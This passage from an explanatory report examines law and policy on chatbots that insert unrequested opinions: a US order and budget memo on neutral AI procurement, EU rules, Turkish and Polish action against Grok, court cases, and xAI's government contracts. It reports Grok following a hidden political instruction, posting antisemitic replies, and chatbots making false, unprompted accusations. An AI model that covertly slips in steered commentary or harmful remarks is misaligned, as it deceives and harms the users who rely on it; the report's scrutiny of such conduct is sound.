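The exception makes the order unusually relevant to editorial insertions. A developer may supply a model that gives a partisan judgement when a user asks for one, but may not deliberately build in judgements that users neither request nor can readily discover. Under the order, vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and the government must avoid demanding model weights where practicable. If a vendor breaks the rule and fails to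 correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of shutting down the system.

The Office of Management and Budget followed with memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. Agencies must put the principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. At a minimum, they should obtain an acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model or system, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. They can ask for more where it matters, including information about training, system prompts, filters and bias tests. The memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order and the memorandum appear to remain in force, and no agency is publicly known to have ended a contract for a breach of the principles.

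The rule would have been hard to apply to most of the incidents described earlier:

- **Gemini's pictures:** The order cites images like these, but Google did not intend the historical errors.
- **Grok on South Africa:** Someone wrote the political instruction on purpose. If xAI's account is right, that person acted against company policy, and a lawyer could argue that the developer had not "intentionally" encoded anything.
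- **Grok's antisemitic replies:** The published prompt did not contain the instructions that xAI blamed, so an agency that relied on it would have missed them.
- **A slant learned in training:** If nobody intended it, the ban on intentional encoding does not cover it, although false answers to factual questions could still breach the first principle.

The budget office wrote the guidance on neutral AI and also helps to run the America.gov chatbot. A refusal to say who won the 2020 election is hard to reconcile with the truth-seeking principle. But the order is aimed mainly at what developers build and agencies buy, so an instruction written by the agency may fall outside the ban on developers encoding judgements, even though it would affect users in the same way.

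The definition of ideology is also one-sided. Brookings points out that it includes "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", and argues that the administration is pressing companies towards conservative beliefs in the name of neutrality. Supporters can reply that the second principle bans all partisan judgements and mentions DEI only as an example. That reading would protect liberal users as well, but vendors will probably focus mostly on the examples their customer chose.

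It is also unclear how an agency would measure neutrality. Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times in new chats and recording the most common answer. Grok scored noticeably further right on the Political Compass Test than in earlier research, but the Pew Research quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal", so a vendor could choose whichever result suited the customer.

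Brookings acknowledges that the quizzes also force a choice from fixed answers and don't resemble ordinary conversations. Most chatbots that first declined to answer did so after one or two reminders, while Gemini kept refusing. The quizzes don't measure how often a chatbot volunteers an opinion in an answer about something else. Brookings wants a shared industry standard that outsiders can test, partly because it found too little information to judge how OpenAI and Anthropic had developed their own bias tests.

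### What European law requires

The European Union has no rule against a chatbot giving an unrequested opinion. Its Digital Services Act applies to online services such as social networks, and places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one of these platforms, so it must assess the risks its service creates, including the spread of illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections and public debate. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

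These duties fit Grok's account on X better than they fit a private chat with Grok, because its replies on X are public posts that other users can share. X must also assess risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Lawyers could argue about whether the update of 7 July 2025 was such a feature or just a small change to an existing one. The law would not prohibit a false but otherwise legal remark about South African farmers, though X might have to consider the effect of thousands of them. Praise of Hitler, by contrast, can be illegal in some member states.

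The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the models behind them. Three parts could apply to inserted commentary, but only in unusual cases:

- **Manipulation:** The act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A stray political sentence would rarely meet that test. A chatbot that quietly pushed distressed people towards a dangerous decision might.
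- **Elections:** A system that an operator intends to use to influence how people vote falls into the act's high-risk category. An instruction to slip campaign messages into recipes could qualify, but the detailed duties for this category do not apply yet.
- **Powerful general models:** Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice that helps companies comply includes harmful manipulation among those risks. In July 2025, xAI agreed to sign only the code's chapter on safety and security.

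The act also requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. That would not have helped the user who asked Grok about a cat, who already knew this but did not know about the instruction behind the answer. The act contains no general duty to show users a system prompt or the hidden text added to their messages.

### Turkey, Poland and the European Commission

Turkey acted fastest against Grok in July 2025. On 9 July, a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts, and prosecutors opened an investigation into replies that allegedly insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Turkish law makes insulting the president a crime, so the authorities did not need a special rule for chatbots. Grok itself remained available in Turkey, and the block did not require xAI to explain why Grok had written the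 posts.

On the same day, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said his government would report Grok to the European Commission over offensive remarks about politicians, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk. He wanted the Commission to investigate and, if appropriate, fine the company. Many of the Turkish and Polish replies were probably not insertions, because users had provoked at least some of them. The governments objected to what Grok had published and cared little whether it was an insertion.

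The Commission discussed the replies with company representatives the following week. In September 2025, it sent X a formal request for information about Grok that included questions about the antisemitic posts. No penalty for those posts is publicly known. The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December was for its blue check marks, its advertising records and researchers' access to its data. In January 2026, the Commission opened a separate formal investigation of Grok that centres on sexualised images.

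The European process is slow, but it can produce evidence that a Turkish court order does not, because the Commission can demand internal documents and fine a company for misleading answers. If X gave the Commission the ablation results from July 2025, European officials may know more about the cause than the public does.

### Cases about what chatbots said

People harmed by a chatbot's remark can try to sue, but there are few decided cases, and none of the best-known ones concerns a clear editorial insertion. The closest on the question of responsibility is a Canadian case against Air Canada, cited by Aaronson and Moreno. When a passenger asked about bereavement fares, the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about claiming a refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this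 argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

The tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the fact that the passenger had asked the question. If an airline is responsible for a requested answer on its website, it could hardly avoid responsibility for an unrequested remark in the same answer. However, the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and the passenger could show exactly how much money he had lost, which someone who reads an unwanted opinion about South Africa usually can't do.

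Defamation law protects people from a chatbot's damaging false statements. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and it wrote that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters had no part in the lawsuit and the journalist had not asked about him, so the accusation was unprompted, though it was more an invented fact than a comment. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had not believed the accusation, ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damage.

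A case over Grok's replies on X could turn out differently, because ChatGPT had made its claim to one sceptical reader, while Grok posts in public to people who may never have used a chatbot or seen a warning. A lawsuit over Grok's false description of the woman in the military video would have raised that question, but none is known.

In another American case, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025. It alleged that Google showed people who searched for the company AI summaries with the false claim that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River. These people had not asked a chatbot about the company's legal troubles, so the case is closer to an unprompted statement than the Air Canada one, although it again concerns a supposed fact and not an opinion.

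### xAI's government contracts

xAI still received a US defense contract after Grok's antisemitic replies. On 14 July 2025, six days after the company disabled Grok's replies on X, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had presumably prepared the agreements before the incident, but they did not remove xAI from the announcement.

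The incident may have delayed a second agreement. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration had been about to offer Grok to federal agencies but dropped the plan after the antisemitic replies. Later that month, WIRED reported that the White House had told the agency to add xAI again. On 25 September, the agency announced that federal departments could use Grok for 42 cents each until March 2027. At that price, a delay of a few weeks cost xAI almost nothing in direct revenue, though it may have given competitors a head start with new customers.

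Aaronson and Moreno recommend that governments stop buying chatbots from companies with a poor record of protecting users. But a year after the agreement, the General Services Administration launched America.gov, which runs partly on Grok.
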